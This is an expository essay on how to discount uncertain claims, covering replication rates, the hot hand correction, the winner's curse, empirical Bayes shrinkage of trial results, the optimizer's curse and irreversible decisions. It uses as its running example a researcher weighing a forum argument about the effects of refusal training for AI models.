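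By then, claims with higher forecasts were replicating more often. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that in the second round, 78% of the claims rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. In the last round, in August 2026, the figures were 61% and 29%, and only 8 of 15 teams scored below 0.25. That round had only 41 claims, all from a different project on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says automated forecasts must consistently score below 0.20 to be practical.

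However, the forecasters may have relied heavily on the statistics. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used only the original p-values to forecast the results of earlier replication projects, and did so more accurately than prediction markets. They estimate that in experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 25% chance of reaching significance again in a study of the same size. The chance is 40% at a p-value of 0.01 and reaches 80% only at p-values below 0.00006.

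In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when told how strong the original evidence was.

Dai's post has no p-value or sample size, so a reader who weighs it is more like the laypeople who judged by plausibility alone. If those laypeople were equally accurate on sound and unsound claims, their 59% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 59/41, or about 1.4. That ratio would raise the researcher's probability that Dai is right from 20% to 26%, about as much as the better result from Jones and colleagues' persuasion experiment.

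### The hot hand

SCORE tested only positive claims, so it provides no failure rate for debunkings (claims that an accepted effect does not exist). Debunkings can also rest on weak evidence. Vu and Faridani consider a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 and estimate a 16% probability that its true effect is close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers that probability to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.4), because a study that small often misses a real effect.

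A debunking can fail because it has too little data or because its method is flawed. The best-known example of a flawed method concerns the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported that 91 of 100 fans held this belief. They then looked for the effect in professional games and in an experiment in which 26 university players took up to 100 shots each.

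The experiment was a cleaner test than games, where defenders may guard a hot player more closely and the player may try harder shots. Gilovich and colleagues compared each player's hit rate after three hits in a row with his or her hit rate after three misses in a row. The average difference was about 3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. They concluded that the hot hand was an illusion and that people see patterns in random sequences. Psychologists later used the finding as a standard example of how intuition misleads people.

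About thirty years later, the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo noticed a bias in that comparison. They published the correction in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* in 2018. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show the bias if, for each possible sequence, we calculate the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head.

| Sequence | Flips that come after a head | Share that are heads |
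|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 100% |
| HHT | H, T | 50% |
| HTH | T | 0% |
| HTT | T | 0% |
| THH | H | 100% |
| THT | T | 0% |
| TTH or TTT | None | Left out |

All eight sequences of three flips are equally likely. In six of them, at least one flip follows a head, and the share of those flips that are heads averages 42% across the six sequences, although the coin is fair. Pooling the flips gives the correct 50%, since 4 of the 8 flips that follow a head are heads. Averaging by sequence gives too low a figure because heads that follow heads are bunched together. HHH has two of them, but it gets the same weight as HTT, where only one flip follows a head and it is a tail.

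Each player's shots in the 1985 experiment formed one such sequence. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of scoring, has an expected hit rate of about 46% after three hits and 54% after three misses. Someone with no hot hand should therefore look "cold" by about 8 percentage points. The players instead looked hot by about 3 points on average. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the bias for each player, the average difference rose to about 13 points and was statistically significant.

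Even after the correction, fans may have overestimated the hot hand, or seen it in players who were merely lucky. But the 1985 conclusion that the hot hand does not exist reversed a common belief, and later analysis of the same data reversed that conclusion. By then, researchers had cited and repeated the study for three decades, using a method that looked obviously fair.

A single case cannot show how often debunkings fail, and this one became famous because it was so surprising. But many of the reversals in family medicine also overturned negative results, so it is not an isolated case.

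## Shrinking a measured effect toward what is typical

Effects in the SCORE replications were typically less than half the size of the originals. A reader of the original study can predict much of that drop before a replication by using a statistical adjustment called shrinkage. It moves an estimate toward the usual size of effects of its kind, and moves a noisy estimate further than a precise one.

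### Noise and a threshold

An estimate is the true effect plus some noise, and its standard error is the usual size of that noise. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each test a drug that truly lowers blood pressure by 2 points, with a standard error of 2 points. Their estimates average 2 points, so the method is unbiased. But an estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 3.9 points here. About 170 laboratories get significant estimates, and those average about 5 points, two and a half times the true effect.

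If journals publish only those 170 results, readers will badly overrate the drug, even though nobody has cheated. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) point out in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the same thing happens when readers focus on promising results.

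Van Zwet and Cator proved that the exaggeration gets worse as a study's power falls and as the significance threshold gets stricter. The power in the blood pressure example is 17%. If journals required a p-value below 0.005, an estimate would have to exceed 5.6 points to be published, nearly three times the true effect. A stricter threshold reduces the number of flukes that get published, but it makes the published estimates of real effects more exaggerated.

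The winner's curse can also make the next study fail. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) describes a researcher who reads that a drug cuts the rate of some event by 35% and calculates that 500 patients are enough to confirm it. If the true cut is 8%, 500 patients are far too few. The second trial will probably find no significant effect, and people will say the first result failed to replicate, even though the drug works a little.

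### Errors of magnitude and of sign

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) distinguishes two ways a statistically significant result can mislead. A type M error is an error of magnitude, measured by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A type S error is an error of sign, and its rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign.

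Gelman and Carlin's example is a study reporting that women at different stages of the menstrual cycle differed by 17 percentage points in their voting preferences in the 2012 US presidential election. The p-value was 0.035, which implies a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls had shown total support for Barack Obama moving by only 7 points during the whole campaign, so they considered a true difference of 2 points at the upper end of what was plausible.

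With a standard error of 8.1, an estimate must reach 15.9 points to be significant. A true effect of 2 points is only a quarter of a standard error, so it barely raises the chance of a significant result. If researchers ran the study 1,000 times, about 43 runs would be significant in the right direction and 14 in the wrong one. The power is about 6%, and the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign is 14 in 57, or 24%. Every significant estimate would overstate the size of the true effect by a factor of at least eight, and the average factor would be 9.7.

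These problems almost disappear in a study with 80% power, where the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12, and about one significant result in a million has the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, but sign errors only below about 10%. Noise alone is therefore much more likely to make a claim that "holds but smaller" look impressive than to make something harmful look helpful.

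The calculation depends on the assumed 2 points, which has to come from outside the study. If Gelman and Carlin had assumed that the reported 17 points was the true effect, they would have calculated a power of about 55%, and the study would have looked respectable. Even a large study can be unreliable when the true effect is small. They also examined a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. Known influences on the sex ratio are very small, and if the true difference was 0.3 points, a statistically significant result would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

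Daniel Lakens, a psychologist who writes about research methods, thinks these concepts add little. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), he argues that the type S error is incoherent as a separate idea because its probability is the same as that of familiar errors in a test of direction. He would rather teach people about inflated effects by other means. In a reply below the post, Gelman defends regular use of both measures but grants that they rest on strong assumptions. They disagree mostly about what to teach and how to plan studies, and Lakens does not deny that selecting for significance inflates effects.

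### How far to shrink

A correction requires a prior, a view of how large true effects of this kind tend to be. The simplest prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation t, which measures how widely true effects spread around zero. The study reports an effect b with standard error s.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible true effect β, given the report, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood:

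exp(−β²/2t²) × exp(−(b − β)²/2s²)

The product is another normal curve, so its average lies at its peak. The peak is where β²/t² + (b − β)²/s² is smallest, and setting the derivative to zero gives β/t² = (b − β)/s². Solving for β gives the best estimate:

best estimate = b × t²/(t² + s²)

The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is near 1 when the noise is small compared with typical effects and near 0 when the noise is much larger.

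Suppose the true effects of tutoring programmes on a test have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, and a study of a new programme finds a gain of 8 points. If the standard error is also 4 points, the shrinkage factor is 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5, and the best estimate of the true gain is 4 points. A study with four times as many pupils would have half the standard error, so the same 8-point result would be multiplied by 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8, giving a best estimate of 6.4 points.

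The remaining uncertainty has variance t²s²/(t² + s²). For the small study the variance is 8, a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which leaves about an 8% chance that the programme lowers scores. For the large study that chance is about 1 in 5,000.

Van Zwet and Cator explain that the raw and shrunken estimates are unbiased in different senses. Statisticians call the raw estimate "unbiased" because, if one programme repeated the same study many times, the raw estimates would average out to the truth, while the shrunken ones would average too low. But a reader has one result and does not know the truth. Across all the programmes that reported 8 points with that standard error, the shrunken estimate is right on average and the raw one is too high. This holds however the reader chose the result, provided the choice depended only on the reported figures, so shrinkage removes the winner's curse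 if the prior is right.

Shrinkage toward zero never changes the sign of an estimate. It can reduce a large benefit to a negligible one and raise the probability of harm toward 50%, but no further. General scepticism about impressive results is therefore not enough to conclude that refusal training for AI models probably does harm. That conclusion requires evidence of harm or a prior that already leaned that way.

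### Learning the prior from 23,747 trials

In practice, t is unknown, so empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from a large collection of similar studies. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, did this with 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which covers health care. They tried to take the main result from each trial.

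Trials measure different things, so the team put every result on one scale by dividing each estimate by its standard error. This gives a z-value, which is just statistically significant at 1.96. The true effect divided by the same standard error is the signal-to-noise ratio. Nobody can observe this ratio, but each z-value equals the ratio plus noise with a variance of 1. The variances of the ratio and the noise add, so subtracting 1 from the variance of the z-values gives the variance of the true ratios.

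A single normal curve would fit badly, because most treatments do little and a few do a great deal. So the team used a mixture of four normal curves, all centred on zero, and subtracted 1 from the variance of each. In the widest curve, for example, the z-values have a standard deviation of 5.65, which the subtraction reduces to √(5.65² − 1) ≈ 5.56.

They estimated from this mixture that the median trial had a power of 13% to detect its true effect, and that 88% of trials had less than the 80% that planners usually want. Planners choose a sample large enough to detect a benefit that would matter to patients, but most treatments turn out to have a smaller one, so low power does not mean that the planners miscalculated. If a trial with the median power reaches significance, it can be expected to exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.9.

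### What a just-significant result is worth

The four curves are enough to work out how far to shrink any particular result. A reader can treat each curve as a group of trials with its own shrinkage factor. On this scale the error variance is 1, so the factor is t²/(t² + 1), where t is the standard deviation of the true ratios in the group. The reader does not know which group a new trial belongs to, but its z-value gives some evidence.

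| Group | Share of all trials | Spread of true ratios (t) | Shrinkage factor | Probability of group if z = 1.96 | Probability of group if z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest effects | 32% | 0.64 | 0.29 | 26% | 2% |
| Small effects | 31% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 36% | 22% |
| Medium effects | 30% | 2.18 | 0.83 | 34% | 58% |
| Large effects | 7% | 5.56 | 0.97 | 4% | 18% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. The weight of a group is its share of trials multiplied by the height of its curve at the observed z-value. Without a constant common to all four groups, this is (share/σ) × exp(−z²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the group's z-values. For the group with the smallest effects, σ is 1.19, so at z = 1.96 the weight is 0.269 × 0.258 = 0.069. The other weights are 0.094, 0.090 and 0.012. Dividing each of the four weights by their sum, 0.264, gives the probabilities.

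The overall shrinkage factor is the average of the four factors, weighted by those probabilities:

0.26 × 0.29 + 0.36 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.83 + 0.04 × 0.97 = 0.63

A gain of 10 points reported by a just-significant trial therefore shrinks to about 6.3. A trial with z = 4 probably belongs to a group with larger effects, and the same calculation gives a factor of 0.81, so a reported gain of 10 points would shrink to about 8.1.

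Within a group with shrinkage factor k, the true ratio has an average of kz and a variance of k, so its average is z√k standard deviations above zero. The measured effect has the wrong sign if the true ratio is below zero. At z = 1.96, the chance of this is 14% in the group with the smallest effects, then 6%, 4% and 3% in the groups with larger effects. The weighted average is about 7%. At z = 4, it is about 1 in 2,000.

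A true effect can also have the right sign but be too small to matter. The same method gives about a 21% chance that a just-significant trial's true effect is less than a quarter of the reported size or has the opposite sign. About 7% of such trials have the wrong sign, so about 14% have a real benefit that is less than a quarter of what they reported.

Van Zwet and colleagues give a median exaggeration of about 1.7 at z = 1.96, while a shrinkage factor of 0.63 implies 1/0.63, or about 1.6. Both are correct. Half of just-significant trials exaggerate the effect by 1.7 times or more, but the 0.63 reflects the average true effect, which a few trials with large true effects raise.

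Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues later analyzed 23,551 Cochrane trials and turned the method into a table that doctors can consult (*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, 2023). They simulated a million trials from a nearly identical mixture and grouped them by p-value.

| P-value of the trial | Median exaggeration | Chance of wrong sign | Chance that an identical trial is significant in the same direction |
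|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.67 | 21% | 15% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 9% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 5% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 | 2% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 1% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 | Under 1% | 86% |

Effects with p-values slightly above 0.05 are exaggerated just as much, so someone who takes noisy results at face value will be misled even without selecting for significance. The last column also shows that a failed replication can be weak evidence against the original result when the two studies are the same size. When a trial's p-value is between 0.001 and 0.005, the sign of its estimated effect is almost certainly right, yet 42% of identical trials would fail to confirm it. Failures in SCORE are more informative because the replications were usually larger than the originals.

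### Trials unlike the database

A doctor reading about a new trial knows the disease, the drug and who paid for the study, so she may object to averaging the trial with thousands of unrelated ones. Van Zwet and colleagues expected this objection from statisticians of every school. They offer the method as an addition to other analyses, and suggest treating the database's estimate of the trial's chance of success as a lower limit if the doctor has good reason to be more optimistic about this trial than about most, or as an upper limit if she has reason to be more pessimistic.

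Under the more exact requirement in the 2023 paper, the table applies when, before seeing the result, one has no reason to expect the trial's statistical properties to differ from those of a randomly chosen trial in the database. Van Zwet and colleagues admit that the database is not a random sample of all trials, since it includes a trial only if someone has reviewed the treatment. They also say the numbers do not carry over directly to other fields, though the general pattern should hold wherever studies are noisy.

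The Cochrane data allow a partial check because the database groups trials on the same question. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* used this grouping to assess the consequences of low power, and found considerable overoptimism among trials that had reached significance. The winner's curse therefore appears in comparisons of trials on the same question, as well as in the fitted curves.

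Another objection is that four normal curves centred on zero always imply that small true ratios are more common than large ones. The Z-Curve Development Team's *A Comparison of the New Look and the Old Look at Z-Values* (2024) calls such assumptions unrealistic, and reports that the method does worse than the team's own when a collection includes more powerful studies than Cochrane's. This is a good reason not to use the Cochrane curves for a field with large, well-funded experiments. The assumption has some support for ordinary medical research. Van Zwet and Cator collected 732 results from 51 articles, using a kind of analysis that researchers run before selecting for significance, and found that small z-values were the most common.

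### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

The method assumes that random noise is the only source of error in each study, which is often untrue. In the Nurses' Health Study, women who took hormones had fewer coronary events, but in a later randomized trial, hormones increased them. No amount of shrinkage toward zero could have turned that reduction into an increase, and a larger sample of women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones would only have made the misleading estimate more precise.

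The formula can account for such errors if their size is guessed. Suppose the studies of tutoring also contain a bias, with variance u², that is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. The factor becomes t²/(t² + s² + u²). If u is 4 points, the factor for the larger study's 8-point gain is 16/(16 + 4 + 16), or 44%, instead of 80%. Even with no random noise, the factor would be only half. But z-values alone are not enough to estimate u, so the Cochrane factors are probably too high for studies that are not randomized.

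Missing studies cause a related problem, because a prior learned only from published successes will be too optimistic. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, studied 326,060 results from the summaries of medical papers, where results just short of significance are rare. They estimated that a significant result was roughly 7 to 25 times as likely to appear in a summary as a nonsignificant one. To correct for this, they kept only the 247,447 results with z-values of at least 2.1 in either direction, and assumed that above this threshold the size of a result no longer affects its chance of appearing. They then worked out which distributions of true effects could have produced the results they kept.

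Chen and colleagues use the example of a trial of a treatment to clear the antibiotic-resistant bacterium MRSA from patients who carry it. The trial found a 30% lower rate of infection (p = 0.03), with a z-value of −2.22. Chen and colleagues shrink the z-value to between −1.49 and −1.39, which corresponds to an infection rate about 20% lower. They estimate a 31% to 33% chance that an identical trial would find a significant effect in the same direction. Shrinking with the four Cochrane curves gives a z-value of −1.46, which is within their range, so two quite different collections of medical studies lead to almost the same answer.

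The correction cannot account for a researcher who calculates twenty results and reports the largest. It also depends on assumptions about the missing studies. If we assume small true effects are more common than large ones, an estimated 10% to 13% of studies have at least 80% power. With almost no assumption about the distribution, the range widens to 5% to 21%, even with a quarter of a million results.

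### The choice of prior

How much a measured effect is shrunk depends largely on which collection of results supplies the prior. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, applied the same method to two collections in which they expected little selective reporting. The first contained 86 results from the Open Science Collaboration's replications of psychology studies, and the second contained 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before a drug's approval.

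| Source of the prior | Worth of a just-significant 10-point effect | Chance of wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology replications | 5.9 | 9% |
| All Cochrane trials | 6.3 | 7% |
| Phase 3 drug trials | 8.7 | 3% |

The difference is reasonable, because companies spend heavily on phase 3 trials and usually run them on drugs that have already shown some promise. But a new study can belong to several classes, and a reader who wants to believe a result can choose the class that best supports it. A narrower class describes the study better but contains fewer cases, so its prior is less certain. Van Zwet and Gelman favour broad collections as a default and more specific information where it exists. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta, who run many online experiments, propose making the choice matter less by adding a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment (*Breaking the Winner's Curse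 with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2025).

Because the Cochrane method measures effects in standard errors, it shrinks the estimates from a trial of 100 people and a trial of 10,000 by the same proportion if their z-values are equal. In the tutoring example, t was a fixed number of points, so a larger study could outweigh the prior. Van Zwet and Gelman acknowledge that their method breaks Bayes' rule as data accumulate. A researcher who studies 100 people and then 300 more will get one answer by updating in two steps and another by analysing all 400 together. Van Zwet and Gelman defend the method as a practical default, since researchers tend to plan large studies when they expect small effects.

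Taking a reported effect at face value still implies a prior, a flat one that treats every effect size as equally likely. Van Zwet and Gelman point out that this amounts to assuming that the effect is probably large. For new problems with no reliable collection of past studies, they suggest a prior centred on zero with a long tail on each side. This prior shrinks estimates that are less than two standard errors from zero by about half, and leaves very precise ones almost unchanged.

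## Discounting an argument that comes with no measurement

A trial report includes a standard error, so a reader can calculate how far to shrink its result. Dai's post has none, so a researcher who finds it convincing comes away with an impression of how much harm her work does. The shrinkage formula still applies, but she has to guess both the prior and how far off her impression might be.

### A guess as a noisy measurement

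Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how to discount an argument that comes with no measurement in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was objecting to donors who multiply several rough guesses to estimate how much good a charity does, then give to whichever charity scores highest. These donors admit that the estimate is rough, but take it at face value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that they should first shrink it toward a prior.

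Karnofsky's everyday example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' ratings. It started each beer with the equivalent of ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88. The site gave no reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed it had once used a higher number, and that the rankings changed dramatically when it switched.

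An estimate of a charity's value doesn't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used a judgement of the estimate's likely error instead. Suppose the values of possible actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new action is worth 10. The formula divides that estimate by 1 plus the square of its error. The adjusted estimate is 5 if the error is 1, 1 if the error is 3, and about 0.1 if the error is 10.

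Bold claims often have large errors. Karnofsky considered estimates so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the stated figure X, which makes the error about X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to 0.1, and a claim of 100 to 0.01. By contrast, someone who simply multiplies by a small probability, assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, will still value a claim of 100,000 at 10.

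Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, suggests judging the error in an argument by imagining that someone improves the reasoning and fills in whatever is missing. The error is how far the answer would probably move. Dai's argument leaves out the length of any release delay, how much of that delay refusal training removes, and what safety researchers would do with the extra time. If plausible answers would move the estimate from serious harm to clear benefit, the error is at least as large as the estimate, and a researcher should discount most of the estimate.

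Two sensible people may still disagree about the error by a factor of three, which could change the answer from 5 to 1. Karnofsky thought people could rarely make the adjustment reasonably by explicit calculation. He relied partly on rules of thumb, such as requiring more evidence for an argument the more he would have to do to follow it.

### The best-looking of many arguments

Dai's post also reached the researcher through selection. Forum users write many arguments about AI strategy, and she mostly sees the ones that impressed other readers. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option will on average be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

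If ten options each have a true value of zero and someone judges them with equal, independent noise, the best-looking one will appear about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. This overestimate grows with the number of options.

| Number of worthless options | How good the best one looks, on average (in standard deviations of the noise) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
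| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | About 2 |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook passage that gives the figure for 30 options. Based on that figure, a reader who encounters 30 worthless arguments should expect one of them to seem very good.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim 2019) includes a short general proof. Compared with the truly best option, the chosen option has an estimate at least as high, because it was chosen for having the highest estimate, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore greater than or equal to the truly best option's error. The estimates are unbiased, so the truly best option's error averages zero, and the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

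The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then often the one that is best. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, people choose the best one 73% of the time and overestimate their choice by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler first printed 0.22 for this case, then corrected it (Smith and Winkler 2007) after a consultant pointed out an error in their simulation.

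This can happen even when nobody writes down numbers. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that a donor who compares charities by how she feels about each of them is also choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates. The same applies to a researcher who feels that one argument is the most important she has read this year.

Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is an overoptimistic estimate of what the choice will bring. The choice itself may still be right. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the best-looking option is still the best choice, and the chooser should expect less from it. But if some estimates are noisier than others, the options with noisier estimates are more likely to look best.

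A reader of Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had an accurate label and held 50 coins. The other nine each held 45, but the reader altered their labels by the difference between two random numbers, so they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of those labels were higher than 50, and anyone who chose the box marked 60 would have got 45 coins instead of 50. A speculative argument can outrank a well-understood project in the same way.

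Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate toward a prior before ranking the options. As with the winner's curse, the right prior also corrects for selection, so the researcher needs no further penalty for the arguments she read and rejected. Suppose the true values of ten arguments are drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in her estimates has the same standard deviation. The highest estimate will be about 2.2 on average. Shrinking it by half gives 1.1, which is the average true value of the argument that ranks first. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and there is no good source for them in AI strategy.

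The curse is weaker when several arguments share an error. If ten arguments all assume AGI is five years away and it is really twenty, they may all be wrong for the same reason, but choosing among them adds less optimism. Comparing the arguments with one another won't reveal the shared error.

### Seven rungs about nanotechnology

Someone who follows a question long enough may see the answer reverse repeatedly. Bostrom illustrates his deliberation ladder by asking whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. He credits parts of the reasoning to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

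| Rung | New consideration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it |
| 2 | Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction | Don't fund it |
| 3 | Someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there before irresponsible ones | Fund it |
| 4 | Responsible people are already ahead, so more money only brings it sooner and leaves less time to prepare | Don't add funding |
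| 5 | Serious preparation starts only once a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer | Launch a project at once |
| 6 | It would be safer to have superintelligence or universal surveillance first, since either could remove the dangers of nanotechnology | Oppose funding |
| 7 | Opposition would antagonise scientists whose help is needed to make the technology safer | Don't oppose it; work with them |

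Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the seventh rung is the last. Dai's argument resembles the fourth rung. A critic of Dai could reply with something like the fifth, that people will take the obscure problems seriously only once powerful AI is in use.

Suppose the probability that another consideration will reverse the verdict is q at every rung. Let p be the probability that the latest rung's verdict agrees with the final one, which is how much someone should trust it. The two verdicts agree if there are no more reversals, which has probability 1 − q. They also agree if there is another reversal and the verdict after it disagrees with the final one, which has probability q(1 − p). Therefore p = 1 − q + q(1 − p), which simplifies to p = 1/(1 + q).

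The current verdict has an 80% chance of being right if q is one in four, and a 67% chance if q is one in two. If being wrong does as much harm as being right does good, acting on the verdict is worth 2p − 1 of its face value, where p is the chance that the verdict is right. That is 60% in the first case and 33% in the second.

The nanotechnology verdict changed direction at all six steps after the first. A standard rule for estimating a probability from a short run of results adds one to the number of reversals and two to the number of steps, which puts q at 7/8. The latest verdict would then have a 53% chance of being right and should count for 7% of its face value. For most questions, 7/8 is surely too high, because a ladder includes only the considerations that reversed the verdict, not the many that supported it, and Bostrom chose this example to show how such reversals happen.

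In this model, p never falls below one half, so a long series of reversals is a reason to have little confidence in the latest verdict, but not a reason to act against it. The model assumes that each new rung is as fragile as the one before. If people find the most important considerations first, q falls with each rung, and later verdicts deserve more trust.

Bostrom suggests that such ladders are rarer in personal life because billions of people have tried to live well and have seen what works. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on plans for the far future. Among other things, he advises against acting hastily, particularly in irreversible ways.

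### What survives the discount

A worked example shows why it matters whether an action can be undone. It uses rates from the SCORE replications, in which about 49% of social science findings held, 41% showed no clear effect and 10% reversed direction. These rates are only illustrative, since they describe published findings and not AI strategy.

Suppose a new argument persuades a researcher that a different project would do 100 units of good over five years. There is a 49% chance that the argument is right, a 41% chance that the project would do nothing, and a 10% chance that it would do 100 units of harm. The project's expected value is then 0.49 × 100 + 0.41 × 0 − 0.10 × 100 = 39 units, or about 0.4 of the original estimate. To work on it full time, she would have to leave her current job, where she would do 60 units of good.

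| Plan | Good promised | Good given up | Net value at face value | Net value after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try a small pilot in spare hours | 10 | 1 | +9 | +2.9 |
| Change projects, locked in for five years | 100 | 60 | +40 | −21 |
| Persuade ten colleagues to do the same | 1,000 | 600 | +400 | −210 |
| Change projects, free to return after one year | 100 | up to 60 | +40 | +11 |

If a plan can't be reversed, it is worth doing after the discount only if the benefit claimed for it is more than about 2.6 times the resources it uses (1/0.39). The pilot easily meets this threshold because it uses so few resources. Changing projects doesn't meet it, and recruiting ten colleagues makes the loss ten times as large.

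The last plan is still worthwhile because the researcher can return to her old job. Suppose she finds out after a year whether the argument was right. If it was, she stays and does the full 100 units of good. If it wasn't, she goes back, having given up 12 units of good at her old job and done at most 20 units of harm. She can expect to do 0.49 × 100 − 0.10 × 20 = 47 net units of good and to give up 0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 12 = 35.5 units. Most of the improvement comes from not spending four more years on a project that does nothing.

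However, being free to return helps only if she learns that she was wrong, and a year may not be enough to show clearly whether a claim about AI strategy is right. If she had less than about a two-in-three chance of finding out, the last plan would lose value too.

The example also assumes that a reversed effect is no larger than the promised one. If it were five times as large, the expected benefit would be slightly below zero, and the action would not be worth taking even if it required no resources. If claims that hold usually deliver half of what they promise, while reversed ones do their full harm, the expected benefit falls from 39 units to 14.5.

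### Where to shrink, and how far

This calculation discounts the new project but not the 60 units from the present job, which is hard to defend if the value of the present job also rests on an unmeasured argument. Multiplying both by 0.39 gives 39 units for the new project and 23 for the present job, so the researcher should switch after all. The discount favours her present work only if she has better evidence for it than for the new project.

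The choice of what to shrink toward matters for the same reason. If she shrinks Dai's claim that refusal training is harmful toward zero effect, she will conclude that her work makes little difference and that little would be lost if she left. Shrinking it toward current practice instead will lead her to conclude that her work helps about as much as people thought, and that leaving could be a serious mistake.

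In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky defends giving weight to current practice. He imagines a drunk person who thinks of a clever reason to jump from a height. That person should distrust the reasoning and do the normal thing, because any correction would come from the same impaired mind. Karnofsky thinks a milder version of this caution suits nearly everyone considering a strange and consequential act. Normal behaviour around heights reflects long experience. Training language models to refuse dangerous requests deserves some deference too, but less, because the practice is recent and nobody has observed its long-run effects.

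Karnofsky also shows that a researcher doesn't always need to know the average. If an argument is uncertain enough, combining it with almost any reasonable prior gives an answer close to the average for that kind of action, whatever the average is. The researcher can then conclude that a proposed project is probably not extraordinary compared with others, even without knowing how much good any of them do.

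Some people object to the size of the discount. The normal curve in Karnofsky's first example treats a true value of 10 as practically impossible. If a few actions are far better than the rest, a high estimate is more likely to be true than the curve implies. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on the 2011 post, said that a normal curve was the wrong prior for some of the post's cases, including the most extravagant claims. He added that even health programmes do not fit a log-normal curve, which has a longer upper tail, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

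Replacing the normal prior with a Cauchy distribution, which has very long tails, can make a large difference. Suppose half of all true values lie between −1 and 1, but a few are huge. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 then shrinks only to 9.8, compared with 5 under the normal prior. But if the error is 10, the same estimate still shrinks to 0.9. Long tails are therefore a good reason to trust a precise estimate of an extraordinary benefit, but a much weaker reason to trust a rough one.

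The assumed spread matters a great deal even without long tails. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results for such charities. The typical cost per life is then about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. He thought the size of this spread was the main disagreement between GiveWell and a rival group that recommended the charities.

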